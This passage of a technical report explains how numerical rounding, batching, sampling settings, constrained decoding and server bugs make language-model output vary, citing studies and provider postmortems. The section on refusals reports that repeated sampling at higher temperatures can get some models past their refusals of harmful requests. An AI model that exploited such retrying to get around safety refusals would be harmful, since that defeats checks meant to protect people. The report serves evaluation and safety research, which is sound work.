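The machine's rounding error depends on the order of the additions. Suppose it has to add 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4, whose exact sum is 1300.2. Working from left to right, it gets 1250, then 1270, then 1290. If it adds the numbers in two pairs instead, it gets 1250 and 46.8, then adds those to get 1300.

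Three digits is close to the precision language models usually use. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, keeps between two and three decimal digits, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 uses its 16 bits to keep about three digits, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001, but it can't represent anything above about 65,500. FP32 takes twice the memory and keeps about seven digits. Chips often hold a running sum in FP32 and round it to BF16 when they store the result, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

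### Random thread order is seldom the cause

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once on separate cores. The H100, a common GPU, has 132 cores. A popular explanation for varying answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the additions varies between runs. This can happen when a program uses "atomic adds", where each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes.

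Thinking Machines found that this explanation is usually wrong, because running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. Programmers can avoid them by having one core compute a whole sum, or by giving several cores fixed parts of the sum and combining their results in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical down to the last bit.

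Cankaya (2026) confirmed this for whole models in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, using two popular programs for running them, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave identical bits. The exception was a version of Qwen3 8B with GPTQ weights. When Cankaya turned off vLLM's usual code for such weights, the replacement used atomic adds and the results changed from run to run.

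### How other people's requests change a sum

The server is therefore deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, processed in the same way, gives the same results. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others determine the batch size, and most serving software lacks batch invariance, so the batch size affects the order of the additions.

To save time, the software divides up the arithmetic differently depending on how many requests the server has. When there are many, it can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to do. When there are few, that would leave some cores idle, so it splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. In the toy example, a busy server would get 1290 and a quiet one 1300. In Cankaya's tests, changing the text of the neighbouring requests never affected a result, but changing their number generally did.

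This happens in three kinds of operation. The simplest is normalization, which rescales a token's values using the average of their squares. In gpt-oss, that means adding 2,880 squares for each token. With a large batch, each core can handle whole tokens, but with a small batch, the software may split a single token's squares among several cores.

In matrix multiplication, every output value is a long sum of products. The software usually cuts the output into square tiles and gives each core a tile. If the output has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and each tile is 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, enough for fewer than half the cores of an H100. The software may then split each sum across several cores. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small batches, and different instructions can add the products in different orders.

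Attention is harder to fix because its sums run over all the earlier tokens and grow with the conversation. When a model generates one token at a time, there is little other work to spread across the cores, so the software often has to split these sums. A common method divides them into however many equal pieces would keep the cores busy. It might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busier one. Thinking Machines instead uses pieces of a set size, such as 256 tokens, so the same 1,000 tokens are always split into 256, 256, 256 and 232.

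The result of attention can also depend on how the server divides a user's own text. Suppose 80 tokens are already in the attention cache, 48 are new, and the software handles the two groups separately in blocks of up to 32. It needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. If it processed all 128 tokens together, it would need only four blocks and would group the additions differently.

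Even when each operation is batch-invariant, results can still vary if the software chooses between different versions of an operation according to the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found several such choices in vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program. For example, the software uses the number of tokens in the batch to look up settings for the expert blocks. It also chooses how to combine results from several GPUs according to how much data the batch sends. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and cache must leave results unchanged, since they control which tokens reach each operation and how those tokens are divided.

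Thinking Machines demonstrate the effect of batch size with an example that makes it look far larger than it usually is. They multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results differed by as much as 1,669. But they had filled the batch and the matrix with evenly spaced numbers from −1000 to 1000, so each result was a sum of 4,096 terms that ran from about a million down to about minus a million and largely cancelled. Ignoring their signs, those terms add up to about two billion, and the difference is less than a millionth of that total.

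### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines then measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where they gave Feynman's birthplace. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Most of the variety must have arisen later, since 992 answers were still the same after that first split. With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical from start to finish.

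The first split came at a point where two continuations were close enough for rounding to reverse their order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report another case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step could therefore explain the whole change. Rumbelow and Watkins also suspected near ties like this when glitch tokens produced different answers at temperature zero.

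Such reversals are rare at any one token, but their effects last. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again while the server handled other traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. Once they differed, they almost never matched for long again.

### How far test scores can move

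Responses that differ in wording often reach the same final answer. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on SGLang changed the model's final answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Rounding differences have more chances to change the answer when a model reasons for thousands of tokens.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with greedy sampling in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of the accuracy across those settings, in percentage points, for a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model of similar size. The 2024 test from AIME, a maths competition, has 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500.

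| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 runs means the best and worst settings differed by at least six of the 30 problems. Someone who compared two models on AIME using one run each could easily mistake a difference in hardware for a difference in ability. Most of that spread comes from the test's small size, since the same model varied by only about one point on MATH500. The text of the answers varied far more than the scores did, and over 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

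Using more GPUs tended to increase the variation in the models' probabilities, perhaps because the software had to combine more partial results. Small batches and the older of the two GPU types, the A100, also tended to increase it. Cankaya roughly ranked the causes by their effect on the computed values: number format, attention code, GPU type, and then batch size and number of GPUs. However, switching from BF16 to FP16 requires someone to change the configuration, while load changes without anyone deciding on it.

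Calculating the logits more precisely fixes only part of the problem. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared greedy answers in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. When the top two tokens were close, they recalculated the logits in FP32, which raised the share of identical answers by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, where the important errors came from earlier layers and recalculating the logits couldn't correct them.

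Mixture-of-experts models can also have near ties inside their layers. For each token, gpt-oss uses only the four top-scoring experts, so a rounding difference can swap the fourth and fifth if their scores are almost equal. The token then goes through a different sub-network, which can turn a tiny error into a much larger one in a single step.

### Telling rounding from a fault

A tester with access to the server can start by sending it the suspect request a few dozen times with no other traffic, using the same token IDs and greedy sampling and clearing the cache before each run. The logits should match to the last bit. If they don't, possible causes include code that uses atomic adds and requests reaching machines with different GPUs or software. If they do match, the tester can repeat the requests with other traffic on the server. If the answers vary only then, they depend on the load.

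The next step is to find the first token where two answers differ and look at the logits there. If rounding caused the difference, you would expect a near tie. If one token was well ahead in one run but lost in the other, an execution fault is more likely than rounding. Later differences are little help, because the two runs were continuing different texts. You can compare later positions by making both runs process the same tokens, as Cankaya did.

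A host can make this easier by logging one extra number at every step, the batch size. Cankaya argues that anyone with this log and a record of the hardware and software can reproduce the original results exactly. To demonstrate this, Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact bits that several types of NVIDIA GPU compute. Given the choices that Xin and colleagues found, it may also help to log how much of each prompt came from the cache.

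If the odd behaviour appears in every run, whatever the load, variation in the arithmetic isn't the cause. If it appears in only some runs, it's worth counting how often, because someone who saw only one of the eight "New York City" answers would have a poor idea of what that model usually writes.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Rounding differences can also change the weights. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the model's answers with fast serving software such as vLLM. A separate training program then calculates how probable each answer was before adjusting the weights. Both programs use the same weights but round differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities.

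The standard update assumes that the answers came from the probabilities the trainer calculated. When they didn't, developers can correct for the difference by giving each answer y a weight:

w = π(y) / μ(y)

μ(y) is the probability the serving software assigned to the answer y, and π(y) is the probability the trainer assigns to it. If a one-token answer has μ(y) = 0.25 and π(y) = 0.30, its weight is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. The weight is above 1 because the serving software produces the answer less often than it would under the trainer's probabilities.

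An answer's weight is the product of the ratios at every token, so small differences compound in a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 1% higher at each of 500 tokens, the weight would be about 145. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but a few extreme weights can still dominate an update, so developers often cap the weights or discard the answers with the largest weights.

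Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on maths problems in three ways. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly with the correction, and also without it when they made the two programs' results identical to the last bit.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect more carefully by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a program that generates answers using exactly the trainer's arithmetic, and keeping everything else the same. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training reward under vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while under VeXact it kept improving and reached 0.753. The average difference between vLLM's token probabilities and the trainer's was small, but in related runs the two probabilities for a token sometimes differed by a factor of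 almost three.

According to the paper, some updates improve only the trainer's version of the model. A change to the weights may look good under the trainer's rounding but not improve the serving software's answers. A small experiment supports this. In the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of tokens became less likely after an update that should have made them more likely, or the reverse. This didn't happen to any tokens when the trainer and the serving software used identical arithmetic. The best combination of corrections came close to VeXact's results, but without an exact run for comparison, choosing its settings was largely trial and error.

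In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch between the training and inference programs to BF16. They collected 1,460 maths problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a working training method should get close to 100%. With standard BF16 training, accuracy peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best correction reached 95%, but the model learned slowly. When they switched both programs to FP16, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller and accuracy reached 99%. The starting model scored about the same on competition problems in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so FP16 seems to help mainly by reducing the mismatch.

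Later results suggest that BF16 isn't harmful in itself. Xin and colleagues repeated one of these BF16 training recipes with identical arithmetic in both programs, and training stayed stable, while the run with standard software collapsed. Coarse rounding does damage here by making two programs produce different results when they should produce the same ones.

Qi and colleagues also note that mixture-of-experts models usually have a larger mismatch, because the two programs may choose different experts for the same token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay, which records which experts the model uses to generate an answer and makes the trainer use the same ones.

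### Implementation can shape what a model learns

The effects of a training mismatch stay in the weights. If the mismatch gives a model a strange habit, anyone who runs those weights correctly will see the habit, even in exact arithmetic. It is a learned anomaly, although a numerical difference between two programs caused it. Ruling out every fault in the service that runs the model therefore doesn't rule out an implementation failure during training.

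A partial failure is easier to miss than a total collapse, which developers would notice and respond to by discarding the model. In one of the VeXact paper's comparisons, the reward under vLLM fell to about 0.4 without a comparable warning in the training loss, which engineers often watch for signs of trouble. Even a successful run can leave what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap, where the weights suit the trainer's arithmetic slightly better than that of the software used to run the deployed model.

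These experiments measured rewards and scores on maths problems. They give no evidence that a mismatch produces a particular preference or goal, and it would be a stretch to explain an assistant's personality this way. A model's developers could test the idea by repeating the training from the same starting point with identical arithmetic in both programs, but outsiders generally can't.

### Whether to tolerate the variation

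The main argument for tolerating small differences between answers is that removing them slows inference. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, vLLM took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 short requests with its usual code. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with better attention code took 42. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down everyone else's. When one of 11 requests in progress needed deterministic output, SGLang's speed fell by 56%, from 931 to about 415 tokens a second.

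Many users gain little from batch-invariant code, because the sampler chooses tokens at random anyway. Gond and colleagues therefore propose accepting the slowdown only when someone needs a repeatable answer. Their system generates tokens with the fast code, rechecks them in groups using a fixed order of additions, and goes back if a token doesn't match. But *CoRun* (2026) found this slower than ordinary batch-invariant code when every request had to be repeatable, as in model evaluation and reinforcement learning.

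Repeatable answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. In the toy sum, a server that always added from left to right would always get 1290, which is further from 1300.2 than the answer it gets by adding in pairs. A repeatable test score can be misleading in a similar way. It would be the same every time on one setup, while another setup with equally good arithmetic might get six more problems right. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many random samples and reporting error bars. For their reasoning model in BF16, going from 16 to 64 samples per AIME problem reduced the standard deviation across settings from 1.7 points to 0.4. (They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.)

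*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference more generally, arguing that variability is valuable in itself. Yet it also cites work by Berk Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero. That kind of variability seems to have little value, because it depends on a server's load and gives no information about the range of answers that are plausible under the model.

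Thinking Machines call it "defeatism" to tolerate small numerical differences. They worry that engineers who expect such differences will widen the margin on a failing test and miss a real bug. A compiler bug at Anthropic, described in the section on services, shows that precision errors can have visible effects. Gond and colleagues want determinism only for some requests, but they agree that determinism helps developers isolate bugs that appear only with particular batches. An engineer who can't reproduce a strange answer has little chance of finding out which stage produced it.

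Preventing these differences also slows the software less than it used to. Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast code and held constant only the choices that had depended on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took about 1.6 to 10 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant code throughout training and serving and claims minimal overhead.

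For casual chat, it seems reasonable to accept the variation as long as it only affects near ties. Exact repeatability matters much more in reinforcement learning, where rounding can ruin a training run, and in debugging. A host can serve ordinary users with the fast code and keep a batch-invariant copy to investigate answers they complain about.

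## Check the sampling settings

A service can compute every probability correctly and still produce odd text, because the output also depends on how the sampler picks tokens from those probabilities. With a temperature of 1 and no cutoff, it draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Most services use other settings, and changing any of them can alter what the model appears to know, refuse or prefer, even though only the configuration has changed.

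### What the settings do

Suppose only four tokens are possible, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax step:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the probabilities, which raises A's share, and at T = 2 it takes their square roots, which raises D's. As T approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%, which gives greedy sampling.

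Three other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the shortest list of tokens, starting from the most probable, for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K ≥ p.
- Min-p keeps every token for which pᵢ ≥ m · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and m is a number the operator chooses.

The sampler then divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so qᵢ = pᵢ / Z.

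| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cutoff | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| T = 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| T = 2 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.2 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |

Top-p keeps C because A and B together reach only 0.80. Min-p sets its threshold at 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 and gets the same result here, but the two rules can differ a lot when the model is confident. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows whose next word is "light" with a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cut that to 34.4%. Top-p brought it back to only 38.2%, whereas min-p removed every word except "light" and "sunlight" and raised "light" to 80.9%.

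Two services can list identical settings and still sample differently, because the order of the steps matters too. If the sampler applies top-p 0.9 before a temperature of 2, it removes D. In the reverse order, A, B and C add up to only 88%, so D stays and the sampler picks it 12% of the time. The popular program llama.cpp removes unlikely tokens before applying the temperature by default, while Nguyen and colleagues describe applying the temperature first.

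Operators use cutoffs because small probabilities add up over a long answer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad token, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One bad token may do little harm, but the model then has to continue a text that contains it.

### Loops at one end, nonsense at the other

Greedy sampling avoids unlikely tokens, but *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that choosing the most likely text made the models of that time repetitive and generic. Sampling with no cutoff allowed too many unlikely tokens, and in one example the model invented a word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. The paper proposed top-p as a compromise.

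*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) helps explain the repetition. Once a sentence had appeared, the model usually gave it a higher probability of appearing again, and the effect could be stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy sampling has no randomness to break such a loop. Anyone who sees repeated sentences should try a higher temperature before looking in the weights for a preoccupation with their subject.

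Even recent models can break down when the temperature is too high. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the other seven lost at most 10. For those six, the share of replies that ran into the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but they didn't choose wrong answers more often. Each test used only 50 questions, but the collapse also appeared when La Rosa ran the most fragile model in different software at full precision.

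Someone who never sets a temperature still gets a default, which is 0.6 in the settings file for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The length limit is another setting to check. In that experiment, even at a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3 reached the limit of 1,024 tokens on 47% of its exam answers because it is wordy, and a careless grader could mistake the cut-off answers for a lack of knowledge.

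### Scores that move with the seed

A random sampler starts from a number called the seed, and a different seed gives different draws. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each and report that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on small maths tests. They call this variation a standard deviation, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions can't be much above 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed average scores by up to 15%, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8%.

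Published comparisons often mix such settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list papers that tested models on the same 30 AIME problems with temperatures from 0 to 0.7, length limits from about 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and from one to 64 answers per problem. They also retested several small models that developers had made by further training the same DeepSeek model, and found that the reported improvements were within the range of the original model's chance variation. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

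Some tests are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from general rules that have exceptions, found no significant differences across 20 seeded samples for any combination of model and condition. How much a particular test varies has to be measured, which is harder on public services because, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers don't let users set a seed. The only option there is to repeat each question and report the spread of results.

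### The dispute over min-p

Min-p shows how easily a sampler can get credit for something else. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it beat other samplers, especially at high temperatures. These are some of their accuracy figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
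| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p's lead at 1.5 is enormous, but its score there is about half of what either cutoff achieves at 0.7.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and disputed nearly all of it. The original paper had left out a third of the human readers' scores, those for plain temperature sampling. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve comparisons on the readers' scores, min-p won only one after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also tested a range of models on GSM8K, trying the same number of settings for each sampler, because trying more settings tends to raise a sampler's best score. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers, although it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models with a different prompt format.

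La Rosa's results fit both sets of findings. On six models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no cutoff improved on plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. La Rosa also tested cutoffs at 1.3 on four models whose accuracy had collapsed. Every cutoff helped, and the best one brought each model back to within six points of its score at 0.7. So min-p does seem to improve maths scores, but mostly by repairing damage that a lower temperature would have avoided. This doesn't settle whether it helps with fiction, where people may want a high temperature for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found weak signs of a benefit there, though at temperatures where readers liked all the samplers' output less.

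Remaining differences between samplers may be too small to detect without sampling many answers per question. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran min-p and top-p with the same random draws wherever possible. The two texts had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and about 94% after 1,024, yet accuracy barely differed between the pairs of samplers they measured. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference would take 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks and about 210 on AIME 2025.

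### Refusals that depend on the draw

Safety researchers often send a harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the seed changed the label on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

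Counting partial help as refusal lowers the average of those percentages across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. The percentages also grow with the number of attempts, since a model that complies 5% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 replies. Some of the changes came from the labelling. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge gave inconsistent labels to 9 of 154 sets of five identical replies.

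In Larsen's closer study of Llama, 89% of requests about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Inconsistent refusals on a subject may therefore mean that training left unclear which requests to refuse.

Temperature affects models differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising it from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models at temperatures up to 2. For requests that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of the replies were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten replies was coherent and didn't refuse, so a user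 who keeps retrying may get past the refusal.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the sampler. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between judges was 0.990 for refusals of harmless requests but only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline replies. Greedy sampling doesn't remove all the variation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0–4.3% of verdicts changed between greedy runs because of the batching effects described in the previous section.

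### When software forces a format

Many applications need output in a strict format such as JSON, a standard way of writing data for other programs. The software can enforce the format by blocking every token that would break it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the rules allowed only C and D in the example above, their probabilities would rise from 15% and 5% to 75% and 25%. Their total before rescaling, Z, was 0.20, so without the rules the model would have produced a blocked token 80% of the time. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that this distortion is small when Z is close to one and large otherwise.

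Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can produce different answers from letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid ones. Suppose a program accepts only one-word answers to the Peru question. With the earlier invented numbers, the model starts with "Lima" 72% of the time and "The" 27%. The software allows "The" because it is a valid word, then blocks " capital" and forces the answer to end, so more than a quarter of the answers would be "The". If the software instead let the model finish and discarded the longer answers, about 98% of those left would be "Lima".

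Low values of Z are common at the start of an answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model about to write "The answer is 14." may give very little probability to the opening brace that JSON requires. Once the software forces the brace, the model is continuing a text it would rarely have written. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives an example in which the format forbids the comma that the model would normally write next in a large number, so the model may write "890000" instead. If the model was going to write 89,000, the answer is ten times too big and looks like an arithmetic error.

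Another problem is that a model's tokens don't always match the units a format's rules describe, such as brackets and names. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a token may cover several of these units or part of one. Software that accepts only one unit at a time would stop a model from using the single token "():" in Python and force it to write the same characters with unusual tokens, which can lower its performance.

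The rules may also be incomplete. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studied software that enforces the rules of the programming language TypeScript but supports only part of the language. In one case, it blocked a call to a function that the model hadn't defined yet, so the model had to call an existing function instead. The resulting programs were less probable under the model and less often correct. Formats can also cause endless output. JSON allows blank space in many places, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) cites reports of models filling their answers with it in several JSON tools, including OpenAI's.

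You can test for these problems by asking the same question without the format and comparing the content of the answers. If you have access to the server, you can also log Z at each step and look for the point where it drops.

### Before saying that a model "refuses" or "believes" something

A claim about what a model does should come with the settings under which it did it:

- the temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p values, the order in which the software applies them, and any penalty for repetition
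- the length limit, any enforced format, and the reasoning effort, whose default the next section discusses
- the number of replies, the seeds if the service allows them, and how many replies showed the behaviour
- who or what judged the replies, and with which instructions

The next step is to vary the settings one at a time. A good starting point is to compare a few dozen replies at the service's normal settings with the same number at a temperature of 1 and no cutoffs, which shows what the function's own probabilities produce. If the behaviour appears only with a cutoff or a forced format, it belongs to the served model's configuration. If a setting makes no difference when it should, for example if top-k 1 gives varied answers that near ties can't explain, the sampler may have an execution fault like the faulty top-k operation in the next section.

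Estimates from small samples can be far off. A model that complies with a request 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of refusing ten times in a row.

A single greedy answer is particularly easy to over-interpret. If a model assigns 51% to "yes" and 49% to "no", greedy sampling will produce "yes" every time, which looks like a firm belief. The greedy answer also may not be the most probable whole answer, because greedy sampling picks each token without considering what could follow it. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.50 and B with a probability of 0.30. The best continuation of A has a probability of 0.4, and the best continuation of B has a probability of 0.9. Greedy sampling picks A and produces an answer with a probability of 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, but the best answer beginning with B has a probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27.

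The same thing can happen with refusals. If a model begins its reply with "I can't" 40% of the time, "Sure" 35% and "Here" 25%, and the last two always lead to compliance, a greedy test will record a refusal every time, even though sampling from the model's probabilities would produce compliance 60% of the time.

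## Check the service: documented cases of silent degradation

The checks so far depend on repeating the request that produced a bad answer under the same conditions, which often isn't possible in a large service. The provider runs many copies of a model on several kinds of chip, and other software selects which copy gets each request and what text goes with it. A fault may affect one request in a hundred and vanish on the next try. Users get a worse answer with no error message. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how several such faults began and how long they lasted.

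### Requests that went to the wrong servers

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to complain that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending ordinary short requests to servers configured for a coming version of the Sonnet 4 model that could read a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why.

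At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Misrouting affected users unevenly, which these averages don't show. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Rates also differed between the Amazon and Google cloud services through which companies can buy access to Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

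Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished rolling it out on every platform by 18 September. Ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to detect the bug in its first weeks. Even if every misrouted request had turned a right answer into a wrong one, a score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, less than half the standard error of a typical 500-question test. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would have missed the bug however many requests were misrouted. Anthropic now plans to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. It also admits that when complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them with a change that looked routine.

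### Stray characters and garbled text

The second Claude bug was easier to see. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A change meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic was affected. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

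A few weeks later, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, saw something similar. One answer explained a piece of code in English, then switched to Korean for its last sentence. OpenAI attributed the problem to a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may produce (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo, 2025). The bug led to token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes continued in another language. OpenAI estimates that this happened in less than 0.25% of sessions.

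These two faults look alike to a user, but on Anthropic's account the Claude servers computed wrong probabilities, whereas in the Codex case the software gave the model a strange sequence to continue. The switch to Korean may have been what the model's function predicts for that sequence. Someone who replayed the saved tokens on a faithful reference implementation might have seen the Korean again and wrongly concluded that the whole problem was in the weights.

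Memory errors can also produce odd characters. In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's own account, engineers couldn't reproduce the errors in their standard test environment. The errors appeared only when they imitated the live system and increased the load, and even then in just 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

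Zhipu uses separate machines for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. The first machine fills the attention cache and sends it to the second. Roughly, the main bug worked like this:

1. A request ended early, and the second machine marked its cache memory as free.
2. The machine gave that memory to another request.
3. Data from the first request was still arriving, and it overwrote part of the new request's cache.

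The model then continued the conversation from stored values that were partly wrong. Engineers fixed this by making the second machine wait for confirmation that no more data was on its way. They also found a bug that let the model read cached data before that data had finished loading.

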